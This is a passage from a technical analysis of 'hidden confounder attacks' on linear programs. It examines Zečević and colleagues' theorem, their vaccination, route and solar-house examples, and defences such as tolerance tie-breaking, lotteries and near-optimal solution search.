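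For the three scores above, this gives about 50%, 41% and 8%. Treating a solution as a label is more than a loose analogy, because an attacker who uses the gradient of a classifier's loss usually computes it through these probabilities, and so through a smoothed LP.

The mapping is weaker for the input. In the classifier's LP, the cost vector is the list of scores that the network has already computed from the image, so attacking the LP directly would mean editing those scores. Lowering "panda" and raising "gibbon" by just over 0.1 each would, unsurprisingly, change the label. Attacks on image classifiers surprised people because tiny changes to thousands of pixels could add up to such a shift in the scores.

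A large LP can reproduce this effect without a neural network. In the earlier example of two routes with 100 links each, changes of 5 metres per link added up to a difference of 1 km between the routes. The mapping is therefore closest for LPs whose competing solutions differ in many entries, and much less useful for understanding a choice between two people.

### Is a changed solution an error?

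Zečević and colleagues reject the naive mapping for a different reason, which they call the missing semantic component. A person who looks at the altered photograph of a dog still sees a dog, so the label "washing machine" is wrong. People can't judge the LP's solution this way. Two matchings may look very different as lists of zeros and ones, but people "measure LPs only on their objective", and by that measure the two are almost equally good.

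The objection combines two human judgements. The first concerns the input, since a person can't see that anyone has altered the photograph. This carries over to LPs fairly well, because a planner with thousands of scores is unlikely to notice changes in the third decimal place, and a limit on the size of the changes can stand in for the human eye. The second judgement, that a person knows what the output label should be, doesn't carry over to LPs.

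Whether it is really missing depends on what the cost vector represents. Suppose a planner's scores express only her preferences between candidates. Nothing beyond those scores makes Ben the right choice, and if they were tied, she would have no reason to complain about either outcome. If someone lowers Ben's score slightly and Cleo gets the place, the planner has lost 0.01 by her original scores. She might mind the tampering, but she could hardly call the result a blunder, so in this case the objection holds.

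It is weaker when the cost vector estimates something that exists independently of the LP. A navigation program might record that the bridge takes 30 minutes and the tunnel 31. If an attacker changes the figures so that the program chooses the tunnel, the driver can time the journey and find that the choice was wrong. If the original figures were accurate, the driver loses only a minute. But if the tunnel takes 50 minutes because of an accident that the data missed, a tiny change in the figures makes the trip 20 minutes longer. The true travel times serve as the correct label, so we can say that the solver's answer is wrong without a theory of causes.

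People also have expectations about solutions that go beyond the objective. Zečević and colleagues give an example in which an altered LP sends a car from New York to San Francisco through Canada, and they concede that a conscious driver would surely notice the border. Their claim that people have no general expectation about which optimal solution an LP returns is therefore too strong. The naive mapping instead lacks a stated standard by which the new solution is worse, and the LP's own objective can't supply one when the solutions nearly tie.

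### Does an attack need a gradient?

Because attacks on networks usually follow gradients, Zečević and colleagues also conjecture that differentiability is necessary for their attack on mathematical programs. They state this informally and offer no proof. In the preprint, they write that an adversarial attack depends on gradient information. In the journal version, they write that it "typically" does, but they still call differentiability necessary and conclude that only differentiable LP solvers can be used.

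If the conjecture means that an attacker must compute a gradient, it is false for LPs. The tie formula gives the smallest change that makes another solution tie with the current one, and inverse optimisation finds the smallest change that makes a chosen solution optimal. Neither requires smoothing. For Ben and Cleo, the smallest change that works is just over 0.005 per score, and the gradient step moved each score by more than twice that.

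An attacker who can only submit cost vectors and see the resulting solutions doesn't need a gradient either. With the scores unchanged, Ben gets the place. Lowering his score and raising Cleo's by 0.01 each gives it to Cleo. The attacker tries the midpoint, 0.005, and keeps halving the interval in which the solution switches. Ten queries locate the switch to within 0.00001.

For LPs, unlike for neural networks, this search is guaranteed to find the smallest change along the chosen line that makes the old solution no longer optimal, though another direction might need a smaller one. This is because the cost vectors for which a given solution is optimal form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. An attacker who moves in a straight line away from the original costs therefore can't re-enter the set after leaving it.

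Attacks that use only a model's decisions are also well established for image classifiers. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one that receives only the top label from the network. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and restores groups of values to those of the original photograph. After each restoration, it queries the network and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong. A program trained by reinforcement learning selects which groups to try and how large to make them.

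In tests on CIFAR-10, 61% of the attacks produced a wrong label chosen in advance while altering no more than 1% of the image's values, compared with 25% for an earlier method called SparseEvo. These changes count as small because they alter few values, though each value may change a lot. The networks in these tests have gradients, so the result shows only that an attacker can succeed without using them. Tree ensembles provide stronger evidence because they have no useful gradient and attackers still fool them. Zečević and colleagues themselves cite a decision-based attack by Brendel and colleagues (2018) in the first sentence of their introduction.

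The conjecture could instead mean that a smoothed version of the solver has to exist, but that requirement would exclude almost nothing. The gradient formula uses only the solver's solutions for noisy cost vectors, so an attacker can smooth any exact LP solver, even one that isn't differentiable, provided the feasible region is bounded and non-empty. The formal definition of a hidden confounder attack requires only that a suitable altered cost vector exists, and doesn't involve gradients.

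Smoothing is still a practical way to search for an attack when an exact calculation would take too long, which can happen when some variables must be whole numbers. The noise method only requires running the solver repeatedly. The attacker can also choose an F other than the distance between solutions. The same method can push the solution towards a higher or lower value of any quantity that depends smoothly on it, including one that the LP leaves out.

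## How can a hidden confounder turn a changed solution into an attack?

Zečević and colleagues look at where the cost vector comes from to find a standard for calling a changed solution worse. If it comes from data about people, two nearly tied solutions may differ in a property of those people that the data omit. An attacker who knows that property can use it to choose between the solutions.

### From data to a cost vector

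The construction starts from a true SCM, M∗, which in the vaccination plan contains wealth, health and priority. The planner's model M contains only health and priority, so wealth is a hidden confounder of M. The planner sees neither model. She has only a data set D, which lists the health and priority of a sample of people, and she turns it into a cost vector with some rule φ (phi):

φ(D) = w, where D is a sample from p_M

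Here p_M is the probability distribution of the data that M generates. The rule expresses a policy, such as giving vaccine slots to people with poor health and high priority while the others wait. Zečević and colleagues argue that optimisation problems often come from data, though they accept that this isn't always so. For example, a warehouse uses records of its past sales to decide how to maximise profit.

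The rule φ can't use wealth, because D has no column for it. To see how this helps an attacker, take the earlier LP that chooses two of four people, and suppose Ana owns £30,000, Ben £20,000, Cleo £200,000 and Dan £60,000. The last column gives the change per score at which each pair ties for optimal. The attacker has to change the scores slightly more to be sure of getting that pair.

| Pair | True total score | Total wealth | Change per score |
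|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1.60 | £50,000 | none |
| Ana and Cleo | 1.59 | £230,000 | 0.005 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1.39 | £220,000 | 0.105 |
| Ana and Dan | 1.10 | £90,000 | 0.25 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.90 | £80,000 | 0.35 |
| Cleo and Dan | 0.89 | £260,000 | 0.35 |

An attacker who wants the vaccine to go to wealthy people would prefer the solver to choose Cleo and Dan, but the planner would probably notice changes of 0.35. Replacing Ben with Cleo takes far smaller changes and still raises the total wealth by £180,000. The total wealth is the missing standard for judging one near-optimal solution worse than another.

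In the preprint's appendix, Zecevic and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate such a quantity from the confounder's values for attacks that use gradients. The network is unnecessary for a simple total, because the total's gradient is the list of everyone's wealth.

### The definitions and the theorem

Zečević and colleagues turn this idea into three definitions. First, φ is an *LP-parameterisation based on M* if, for data D drawn from p_M, φ(D) can serve as the cost vector of an LP.

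An LP-parameterisation is *integral* if each data point can be recovered from its own part of the cost vector. In symbols, for every data point dᵢ there is a set I of positions in w such that

dᵢ = φ⁻¹((wⱼ) for j in I)

This meaning of "integral" is unrelated to the usual one in linear programming, where an integral solution consists of whole numbers. Suppose the planner rates priority and ill health from 0 to 9 and computes each score as priority/10 + ill health/100. Cleo's 0.69 can then only come from a priority of 6 and an ill health of 9, so φ is integral. If the planner instead added the two ratings, 7 and 2 would give the same score as 6 and 3, and φ would not be integral.

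The third definition describes the attack. Let C be a hidden confounder of M, let M′ be another SCM that includes C as an ordinary variable, and let M′_C(i) be the value of C for unit i, where a unit is a person or whatever else a data point describes. Then φ is *prone to hidden confounder attacks* if there is an injective function h from optimal solutions to real numbers such that

1. h(x∗) = f(⊕ M′_C(i)), taken over all units i that are active in x∗, and
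2. h(x∗(w)) ≠ h(x∗(ŵ)) for some cost vector ŵ.

The symbol ⊕ stands for any way of combining the values, such as addition, and f is any function of the result. "Active" means the solution uses the unit, for example by giving that person a slot. "Injective" means h gives each solution a different number. In the table, total wealth qualifies as h because all six pairs have different totals.

There are also two assumptions:

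- **Near tie.** Within a distance ε of w there is a cost vector for which the LP has more than one optimal solution.
- **Switch.** For some function F and some ε > 0, the solver returns a different solution for ŵ = w + ε∇F than for w.

The theorem then states that, for an integral LP-parameterisation φ based on M,

M is causally insufficient if and only if φ is prone to hidden confounder attacks.

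The proof from left to right has four steps:

1. Since M is causally insufficient, it has a hidden confounder C outside its modelled variables, so φ and w do not depend on C.
2. Take an SCM M′ that includes C, and build h from the values of C. Zečević and colleagues state that h must exist because φ is integral.
3. The near-tie assumption provides several optimal solutions, and the switch assumption provides a ŵ for which the solver's answer changes.
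4. Since h is injective, it takes different values for the old and new solutions, so φ is prone to attack.

They call the proof from right to left trivial, because the definition of a hidden confounder attack already mentions a hidden confounder.

No one seems to have published a reply to the theorem. *Finding Structure and Causality in Linear Programs*, a 2022 workshop paper by Zečević, Busch and colleagues from the same group, studies how the components of LPs relate to one another rather than attacks on them. Except where cited, the objections below are therefore this report's own analysis, and readers can check them against the definitions above.

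### What the assumptions already contain

The proof depends mostly on the switch assumption. An attack on an LP has to change the solver's answer, and the proof assumes this change happens. The equivalent for image classifiers would be to assume that an altered photograph gets a new label, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to search for such photographs.

The near-tie assumption then adds almost nothing, because if the feasible region is bounded, a switch always implies a tie somewhere between w and the altered vector ŵ. At the last point on the straight line from w to ŵ where the old solution is still optimal, another solution is optimal too. The third step of the proof also misstates the assumption, which provides a tie at a nearby cost vector and not at w itself. This error doesn't affect the conclusion, which relies only on the switch.

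Zečević and colleagues call both assumptions "fairly weak" and similar to those in other research on adversarial examples. They say the switch is straightforward because an ε change can alter the cost vector arbitrarily. But a small change can't, and in the bakery example, no change of less than 0.5 per price alters the plan. If ε can be as large as the attacker likes, both assumptions are easy to satisfy, but the attack need not be small. The definition of proneness doesn't limit the distance between w and ŵ either.

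Zecevic and colleagues admit that the near-tie assumption is more demanding than its counterpart for classifiers, because the feasible region of an LP can have a complicated shape. They defend it by noting that ties occur in their assignment and route examples. This is weak evidence of how common ties are, since they state in the preprint that they chose a starting point close to a tie for the route example to keep the required change small. For a given LP, the distance to degeneracy measures how far away the nearest tie is, so there is no need to assume that one is near.

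Zečević and colleagues also argue that the size of the data set has no influence on the attack, because a hidden confounder belongs to the SCM and not to the sample. Size doesn't affect whether the confounder exists, but it does affect the budget the attack needs. If the scores of 10 people are evenly spread between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores differ by about 0.1, and swapping the last person chosen with the first person left out takes a change of about 0.05 per score. With 1,000 people, it takes about 0.0005.

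The paper describes knowledge of hidden confounders as a strong assumption and relaxes it by requiring the attacker to know only one, whatever the size of the SCM. But an attacker who knows that wealth is a confounder still has to know how wealthy the people in each solution are to choose between solutions, and the number of values needed grows with the number of people.

### Do the scores depend on the confounder?

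The first step of the proof contains a mistake. Although φ does not take wealth as an input, it does take health and priority, and wealth affects both. Otherwise wealth would not be a confounder. The cost vector therefore usually carries information about C.

An attacker can do more with a variable that is only loosely related to the scores, so strong confounding may make an LP safer than weak confounding. Suppose health and priority followed wealth so closely that each person's score was 1 minus their wealth, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Two groups of the same size with nearly equal total scores would then also have nearly equal total wealth, so the earlier bound on regret, 2ε per person chosen, would also limit the rise in total wealth.

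### When different solutions have the same total

The second step of the proof is invalid because φ being integral doesn't guarantee that a suitable h exists. Suppose that Cleo owns £20,000, the same as Ben, and that wealth is the only hidden confounder. The scores still reveal everyone's health and priority, and a change of just over 0.005 per score still replaces Ben with Cleo. But "Ana and Ben" and "Ana and Cleo" now contain the same wealth values, so every function of those values gives both pairs the same number, and no injective h exists. The theorem is therefore false as stated, since all its conditions hold and M is causally insufficient, yet φ is not prone to attack under the definition.

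The definition puts few constraints on M′, so one could avoid this by letting M′ assign Ben and Cleo different values of wealth. But h would then no longer describe their real wealth.

Totals can also coincide when everyone's wealth is different. If the four people owned £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, the richest and poorest together would own as much as the other two. Here the definition can still be met, because h does not have to be a plain total. One could replace the four amounts with the codes 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that every pair has a different sum. But nobody cares about a sum of codes, and an attack that changes it may leave total wealth unchanged.

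Requiring h to be injective creates a deeper problem. An injective h gives every solution its own number, so it changes exactly when the solution changes. The second condition in the definition is therefore equivalent to x∗(w) ≠ x∗(ŵ), the criterion of the naive mapping that Zečević and colleagues rejected as meaningless. They introduced the confounder to separate harmful switches from harmless ones, but under their definition every switch counts as harmful.

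In the preprint, Zecevic and colleagues required the value of h to change by more than a threshold τ. Keeping τ in the journal definition would have helped, because without it a switch that raises total wealth by £1 counts as much as one that raises it by £180,000.

Exact ties cause another problem. When Ben and Cleo tie for the second slot, the LP's optimal solutions include both pairs and every way of dividing the slot between Ben and Cleo. Giving Ben 30% and Cleo 70% is a different solution from giving each half, but the same three people are active in both, so h has the same value for both. The definition therefore works only if it is restricted to vertices.

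### When everyone gets a task

In the standard assignment problem, the constraints give every worker exactly one task. To show that this problem has an integral LP-parameterisation, Zečević and colleagues let each data point stand for one worker. All the workers are then active units, whatever the matching. In the earlier two-worker example, the solver can swap the workers' tasks, but the same people have a task before and after the swap, so their total wealth does not change.

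Therefore, no function built as the definition requires can distinguish one matching from another, so φ can never be prone to attack. Zečević and colleagues instead claim that assignment and shortest-path problems are always prone, because both have integral LP-parameterisations and a modeller's SCM is rarely the true one. This objection doesn't apply to the shortest-path problem, because each data point represents a road segment and different routes use different segments.

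The claim also goes too far because their proof constructs one integral LP-parameterisation for each problem, which doesn't make every LP-parameterisation integral. In the preprint, Zecevic and colleagues describe a vaccination rule that gives all healthy people the same neutral "can wait" scores. Nobody could work out from those scores how healthy each of them was, so the rule is not integral.

In the journal version, Zečević and colleagues ask whether the theorem needs integrality. It seems not to. The attacker needs to know which entries of the solution belong to which person, but doesn't need to recover that person's data from the scores. If the planner added the two ratings together, φ would no longer be integral, but the attacker could still replace Ben with Cleo. Even if the attacker could recover Cleo's health and priority, that would not reveal her wealth.

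### Does the attack need a confounder?

The proof from right to left is valid, but only by definition. An attack that works through a variable other than a hidden confounder does not count as a hidden confounder attack, however much harm it does. It doesn't follow that an LP built on a causally sufficient model is safe.

Suppose the planner starts to record wealth and gives it its own equation, which makes her model causally sufficient if no other common cause is missing. Her policy still ignores wealth when it scores people, so the cost vector is unchanged and the attacker can replace Ben with Cleo just as easily. This rule is not integral, since nobody can recover wealth from the scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the planner could make it integral by writing each person's wealth into decimal places of the score that are too small to affect the choice. By the theorem, φ would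 then not be prone to attack, but the attack would still work.

Whether the theorem counts φ as prone can even differ between two models that generate exactly the same data. In the earlier made-up example, health is h = u_C + u_H and priority is p = −h + 0.5u_C + u_P, with wealth u_C as the hidden confounder. If the three influences are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the data have the same distribution as data from

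h = e₁ and p = −0.75h + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables with variances 2 and 1.125. This second model has no hidden confounder. A planner with the same data and the same rule gets the same LP in both cases, and the same small changes switch its solution. The theorem would classify the rule as prone under one model and not prone under the other, so it can't be measuring how fragile the LP is.

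In the preprint, Zečević and colleagues proved only that a hidden confounder provides a suitable h. They noted that h could also come from descendants (effects of the modelled variables), which need not be confounders. In the journal version, they go further and call knowledge of hidden confounders both necessary and sufficient for this kind of attack. But they also expect similar attacks to exist that use no causal knowledge, so "necessary" can apply only to attacks that bear the name.

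Their informal version of the theorem is even stronger, stating that any φ that identifies individuals is prone to attack unless M is the true SCM. But a model can be wrong without having a hidden confounder, for instance by reversing cause and effect between health and priority. The formal theorem implies that a rule based on such a model is not prone to attack.

### Repairing the theorem

A correct version can drop injectivity and integrality and ask for the shift in the total directly. Let cᵢ be the value of the hidden variable for person i, and let C(v) be the total over the people chosen at vertex v. Suppose there are a vertex v′ and a cost vector ŵ such that

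1. no entry of ŵ differs from w by more than ε,
2. v′ is the only optimal solution for ŵ, and
3. C(v′) differs from C(v∗) by more than τ, where v∗ is the solver's answer for w.

Then an attacker with budget ε can shift the total by more than τ, because an exact solver given ŵ has to return v′. In the four-person example with the original wealth figures, the conditions hold for ε = 0.006 and τ = £100,000. They fail if Ben and Cleo are equally wealthy. Anyone who knows the values cᵢ can use inverse optimisation to test whether the attacker can force a particular solution.

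For a result that doesn't depend on particular values, we can assume that people's wealth has a joint probability density. Two different groups then have equal totals with probability zero, because equality would require the values to satisfy an exact equation. An LP has finitely many vertices, so with probability one every switch from one group to another changes the total. The change may be tiny, so this result can't replace the threshold τ.

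The balanced assignment problem needs a further change. There could be more people than tasks, so that some people are left out, or the hidden value could depend on both the person and the task, written cᵢⱼ. For example, if early vaccine slots are worth more than late ones, cᵢⱼ could be person i's wealth multiplied by the value of slot j. Swapping a rich person's slot with a poor person's would then change the total.

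Part of the original idea survives these repairs. When an LP has a near tie, someone who knows more than the planner may be able to pick whichever nearly tied solution suits their own aims, while barely worsening the planner's objective. But the repaired proof never uses the fact that C is a confounder, so every line would still hold if C were an omitted variable that isn't one, such as distance from the clinic in the earlier example. Causal theory describes one way a planner can overlook a variable, but the attack needs only the variable's values and the near tie.

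### Is there a defence?

Zečević and colleagues consider the question of how to defend against hidden confounder attacks important but "ill-posed". They reason that if hidden confounders and attacks always occur together, a modeller with imperfect assumptions is always exploitable. In the preprint, they had instead expected defensive strategies to follow naturally from greater awareness of modelling assumptions.

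The later view depends on the theorem's equivalence, which does not hold. Even if it did, an attack that always exists somewhere could still be too small to matter or too difficult to carry out. Researchers in causal inference face a similar problem, and they use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result, as Popdonchev (2026) explains in a bachelor's thesis.

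A planner can ask a similar question about an LP without knowing which variable is missing. In the four-person example, an attacker who can change each score by at most 0.006 can change the solution only by replacing Ben with Cleo. The total of any hidden variable can therefore shift by no more than the difference between Ben's and Cleo's values for it. The planner could protect this decision by checking two scores against the original records.

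## Do the published examples depend on hidden confounding?

Zečević and colleagues illustrate their attack with a vaccination plan, a car journey across North America and the energy supply of a single house. In each case, the altered LP returns a solution that is worse on some attribute the LP omits, such as pollution. An attribute can be omitted from the LP without being a hidden confounder.

A convincing demonstration would change the data only slightly, leave the true objective almost as good as before, and cause harm through a confounder. The vaccination plan comes closest. The journey example relies on an attribute that doesn't appear to be a confounder, and the house example meets none of the three conditions.

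### Vaccine slots

The vaccination example uses synthetic data built with wealth as a hidden confounder. Zečević and colleagues report that after one attack step (15 noisy solutions, σ = 0.5, ε = 0.01), people in greater need still get a slot, but the new matching is significantly skewed towards the wealthy.

They describe the change to the scores as unnoticeable and the total scores of the two matchings as close. They show these results in a figure but don't state in the text how many people there were, how far any score moved or how much the total wealth rose. ε is only a step size, so we can't tell from it how small the change was.

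A small change to the scores can't skew a large plan very far unless many scores are close together. Suppose 1,000 people have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the LP gives slots to the top 500. An attacker who can change each score by 0.01 can replace at most about 10 of those 500 people, or 2%, with people just below the cutoff. A drastic shift in total wealth would need a larger change, a few extremely rich newcomers, or a scoring rule so coarse that many people nearly tie.

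It is also unclear what made the attack favour wealthy people. A step that only increases the distance between the old and new matchings might just as well favour the poor, and the text doesn't specify which function F the attack used. There is no comparison with random changes of the same size, which can also switch a solution that starts close to a tie.

The causal role of wealth matters little here. Even if wealth had no influence on health or priority, and each person's score and wealth matched the four-person example only by coincidence, the small change would still replace Ben with Cleo and raise the total wealth from £50,000 to £230,000.

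Confounding can weaken the attack even when the scores don't follow wealth exactly. Take the made-up model with h = u_C + u_H and p = −h + 0.5u_C + u_P, and suppose the planner scores each person by priority minus health. Written in terms of the three outside influences, the score is

p − h = −1.5u_C − 2u_H + u_P

If the influences are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the score has a variance of 2.25 + 4 + 1 = 7.25, and wealth accounts for 2.25 of it, or 31%. The variance in wealth is therefore 31% lower among people with the same score than among people in general, and the typical difference in wealth between two of them is about 17% smaller. An equally variable attribute unrelated to the scores, such as distance from the clinic, would give the attacker slightly larger differences to exploit.

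The confounder affects the plan even before the attack. In this model the score falls as wealth rises, so the planner's rule favours poorer people even though she never sees their wealth. A causal model could explain that pattern, and it might help an attacker who has to guess people's wealth from other data. But an attacker who knows the wealth of the nearly tied people doesn't need a causal model.

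### From New York to San Francisco

The LP in the journey example chooses a self-driving car's route to minimise the total toll, not the distance. The original route crosses the middle of the United States. After what Zečević and colleagues call a minimal change to the tolls, the car travels through Canada, where they assume tolls are comparatively low. The total toll stays about the same, but the route is longer and emissions are much higher. They used 20 noisy solutions and a σ of 0.25, and they give no step size.

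To show that the objective barely changes, they compare the old route at the original tolls with the new route at the altered tolls. The car's owner has to pay the original tolls on either route, so the comparison should use those for both. The choice of tolls makes little difference if the changes are tiny, since one cent on each of 30 road segments adds up to 30 cents. With larger changes, the new route could look as cheap as the old one but cost much more at the original tolls.

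An attack of this kind is possible. Suppose the American route is 4,800 km long and costs $90 in tolls, while the Canadian route is 6,000 km long and costs $91. If each route has 30 segments and they have none in common, a change of less than 2 cents per segment is enough to switch the route. The owner pays $1 more, and the same car driven in the same way emits roughly 25% more carbon dioxide.

The article calls emissions "the hidden confounder", but neither it nor the preprint's appendix claims that emissions influence any modelled variable. A confounder must influence at least two variables, and the article names only one for each road segment, the toll. Emissions result from driving the route. If a government based its tolls on expected emissions, emissions would be a cause of the toll, but still not a common cause of two modelled variables.

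Distance isn't a common cause of two modelled variables either. A longer road segment produces more emissions and often has a higher toll, but emissions are not in the planner's model. The attack also works because Canadian tolls are low for the distance. If tolls closely followed distance, two routes with the same total toll would have nearly the same length, and switching between them would hardly affect emissions.

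When Zečević and colleagues introduce the house example, they write that they can't specify its SCM as they had for the other two examples. But the article describes no SCM for the journey. The journey example omits emissions as an attribute, but they aren't well hidden, since a map shows that the route through Canada is longer.

### Solar panels on a family house

In the house example, the LP minimizes the total cost of supplying a year's energy to a household that uses 3,000 kWh. It sets the sizes of a solar installation and a battery, and the amounts of electricity and gas to buy in each of the year's 8,760 hours. The program has more than 40,000 constraints and over 17,000 terms in its objective.

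Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that they have no SCM for this problem, no function h to compare the solutions, and no integral LP-parameterisation. They replace the SCM with heuristics they don't describe. The resulting attack, which they call approximate, lowers the price of solar capacity.

| | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar price setting | 0.005 | 0.001 | −80% |
| Solar capacity (kW) | 1.76 | 7.15 | +306% |
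| Battery capacity (kWh) | 2.45 | 4.78 | +95% |
| Electricity bought (kWh) | 1,743.06 | 1,013.49 | −42% |
| Total cost (€) | 597.41 | 468.24 | −22% |

An 80% price cut is large, and a household that expected to pay about €600 would probably notice a total 22% lower. If the price is false, the lower total is also misleading, because the household will have to pay the real price for its panels. The new plan's cost then has to be recalculated at that price.

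The published numbers make this possible, although the article's units can't be right, because at €0.005 per kW the original solar installation would cost less than one cent. The total cost in each row equals the capital cost (€161.64 originally and €214.87 after the change) plus €0.25 for each kWh of electricity bought. If capital cost is proportional to battery and solar capacity, both capital costs fit a yearly charge of about €30 per kWh of battery capacity, plus a charge per kW of solar capacity of about €50 at the original price and €10 at the altered one.

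At the original price, the new plan therefore costs

7.15 × 50 + 4.78 × 30 + 1,013.49 × 0.25 ≈ €754

The household expects to pay €468 but ends up paying €754, 26% more than under the original plan. By comparison, *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of fuel imports, counts a design as near-optimal if it costs at most 10% more than the cheapest one. The new plan is well outside that limit, so the attack does not preserve the objective.

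A small price cut could not have produced this plan either. At the original price, the new plan costs about €157 more than the old one and uses 5.39 kW more solar capacity. The two plans cost the same only if the yearly charge per kW of solar falls by 157/5.39, or about €29, a cut of 58%. An attacker who could also lower the battery price and raise the electricity price would still have to change all three by about 30%. Smaller changes might lead to other plans, but the article doesn't report any.

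If the price really fell by 80%, the old plan would cost about €527, and switching to the new plan would save the household about €59 a year. The experiment is better described as an ordinary sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a plan for different prices.

Zečević and colleagues suggest that the harm is a higher risk of fire, or of injury to the workers who install the panels. They write that the fire risk "could be considered the hidden confounder". But both risks are effects of installing more panels, not causes of the prices. In the preprint, the researchers had classed them as causal descendants rather than hidden confounders. They measured neither risk. Solar capacity is a variable in the LP, so the planner can see that it has quadrupled without knowing anything about fires.

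They also observe that this LP seems less prone to attack than the other two. They attribute this mainly to limits on sunlight, roof space and regulation, which prevent any one technology from dominating, and suggest that the lack of integer variables may contribute. The tie calculation gives a simpler explanation for this particular switch, which is that the two plans differ by €157 in true cost and so are not close to a tie.

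### Similar effects without causal models

Researchers who plan power grids and other infrastructure have studied nearly tied solutions since the 1970s, mostly without reference to causation. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, give a small example in which an LP maximises x₁ subject to

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 101, x₁ ≤ 100 and x₂ ≤ 100

(The published example has the first inequality reversed, but its solutions require the direction shown here.) The maximum x₁ is 100, which is feasible with any x₂ from 1 to 100. If someone cares about x₂ but has left it out of the objective, the solver may return either the best or the worst solution for them. An attacker who can change the cost vector could choose which by adding a tiny reward or penalty for x₂.

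They then tilt one edge of the feasible region slightly, replacing x₁ ≤ 100 with x₂ ≤ −99x₁ + 9,901. The only optimal solution is now (100, 1). Accepting an x₁ of 99 instead of 100 would raise x₂ from 1 to 100. Viens and colleagues mention different data sources and cost estimates as possible reasons for such a shift. The effect on x₂ does not depend on what causes x₂.

People can lose out even when nobody changes the data. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only enrol together. The school can admit the twins and any one of the others, or the three others. All four choices are optimal, but under their default settings two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always selected the three others, excluding the twins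 for no reason that the school had chosen.

### Protecting an omitted attribute

A planner who can measure an omitted attribute can add a constraint on it. In the four-person example, she might require the people chosen to own no more than £100,000 in total, which rules out every pair that includes Cleo. The closest remaining competitor to Ana and Ben is then Ana and Dan, so an attacker has to change each score by 0.25 instead of 0.005 to create a tie.

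This works only if the program must choose whole people. The new constraint cuts through the feasible region and creates vertices with fractional values, so after the original attack an ordinary LP would choose Ana, 72% of Ben and 28% of Cleo. The limit on total wealth still holds, but the planner can't give someone 28% of a place. She also has to collect and protect data on wealth, since an attacker who can falsify it can get around the limit.

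If the planner doesn't want a fixed limit, she can use the attribute to choose between nearly tied solutions. The solver first finds the best total score z, then the solution with the lowest total wealth among those that score at least z − δ. The tolerance δ matters because an attack usually breaks an exact tie. In the second version of the example by Viens and colleagues, a rule that considered only exact ties would leave (100, 1) as the only option.

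To choose δ, suppose the LP chooses k people and an attacker can change each score by at most ε. By the same reasoning as for the bound on regret, the original solution scores at most 2kε less than the best solution under the altered scores. If δ is at least 2kε, the original solution is still among the candidates, so the attacker can't make the solver choose one with greater total wealth.

With two people and an ε of 0.006, the planner needs a δ of 0.024. After the attack, Ana and Cleo score 1.596 and Ana and Ben score 1.594, so both pairs qualify and the solver chooses Ana and Ben. This protection can lower the true score of the planner's choice by up to δ + 2kε, or 0.048 here, although in this case it doesn't lower it at all.

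The planner can use a lottery without knowing the attribute. Demeulemeester and colleagues propose controlling the probability of selecting each optimal solution, and they extend the method to slightly suboptimal ones. In the school example, choosing the three individual applicants 40% of the time and each of the other options 20% of the time gives all five children a 60% chance.

For the last place in the four-person example, the planner could toss a coin between Ben and Cleo whenever their scores differ by less than 0.05. Changes of 0.006 per score would then not affect the odds. But Cleo would get the place half the time even without an attack, so the expected total wealth would be £140,000. The lottery would stop the attacker from choosing who gets the place, but it wouldn't protect the attribute. An attacker might also push the difference between scores across the 0.05 limit to bring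 someone into the lottery or keep them out.

Planners can also list the near-optimal solutions and examine them outside the LP, which energy researchers call "modelling to generate alternatives". *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites a study by Sasse and Trutnevyte that found trade-offs between cost and fairness to different regions among near-optimal energy systems. Viens and colleagues suggest that a regulator could rank such a list by criteria such as pollution or market fairness. If the concern is linear, ranking the vertices of the near-optimal region is enough. Some existing tools, including features of Gurobi and CPLEX, can generate alternatives.

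The list of equally good solutions can be enormous. If a network has 20 independent parts with two equally good solutions each, the whole network has more than a million. Methods that produce only a sample can miss important ones. *ORACLE* (2025) found that existing methods left significant areas of the near-optimal region unexplored in a model of the Swiss energy system. It proposes enclosing the region between inner and outer approximations and tightening them until the gap is small enough. This works for any convex optimisation problem, including LPs.

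A planner can't tell from even a complete list which differences matter. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) notes that exploring near-optimal solutions makes it more likely that some reflect objectives missing from the model, but does not ensure that they reflect what the people affected care about. It therefore combines the search with a formal method for comparing solutions by those people's objectives.

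This limitation partly supports Zečević and colleagues' view that a modeller with imperfect assumptions is always exploitable. A planner who breaks near ties by wealth may still let an attacker favour people who live close to the clinic, and she can't write a constraint for an attribute nobody has thought of. But she can protect the attributes she knows about, and checking the data can stop an attack whatever attribute it exploits. In the house example, one quote from a solar installer would have revealed the false price.

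## Which attacks on an optimiser's data need no confounder?

Zečević and colleagues expect that there are attacks related to theirs that use no causal knowledge. Neither the preprint nor the journal version sets out to test one, but the house example has no confounder and amounts to such an attack.

Other researchers have tested several attacks that need no confounder. In their studies, the attacker alters a forecast or the demand on a power grid, and the harm appears in quantities the optimiser already handles, such as the electricity bill or the limit on a power line.

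### Bad decisions from false forecasts

In predict-then-optimise, a model m predicts the true cost vector c from features z, such as the weather, and an LP minimises the predicted cost. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, define the regret as

c·x∗(ĉ) − c·x∗(c), where ĉ = m(z)

The first term is the true cost of the plan that the LP chooses from the forecast, and the second is the true cost of the best plan. If the same vertex is optimal for ĉ and c, the regret is zero, however inaccurate the forecast is.

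An attacker who alters the features z can do more damage than one who alters the costs by the same amount. The forecasting model may magnify the change, as the earlier linear model with 1,000 inputs did. The forecast is also usually wrong to begin with. If x′ is the plan the LP chooses after the attack, the earlier bound on regret becomes

c·x′ − c·x∗(c) ≤ (ĉ − c)·(x∗(c) − x′)

and ĉ − c now contains the model's own error as well as the attacker's shift. This is why a change of half a minute in the data could cost the driver in the earlier example 20 minutes in a blocked tunnel.

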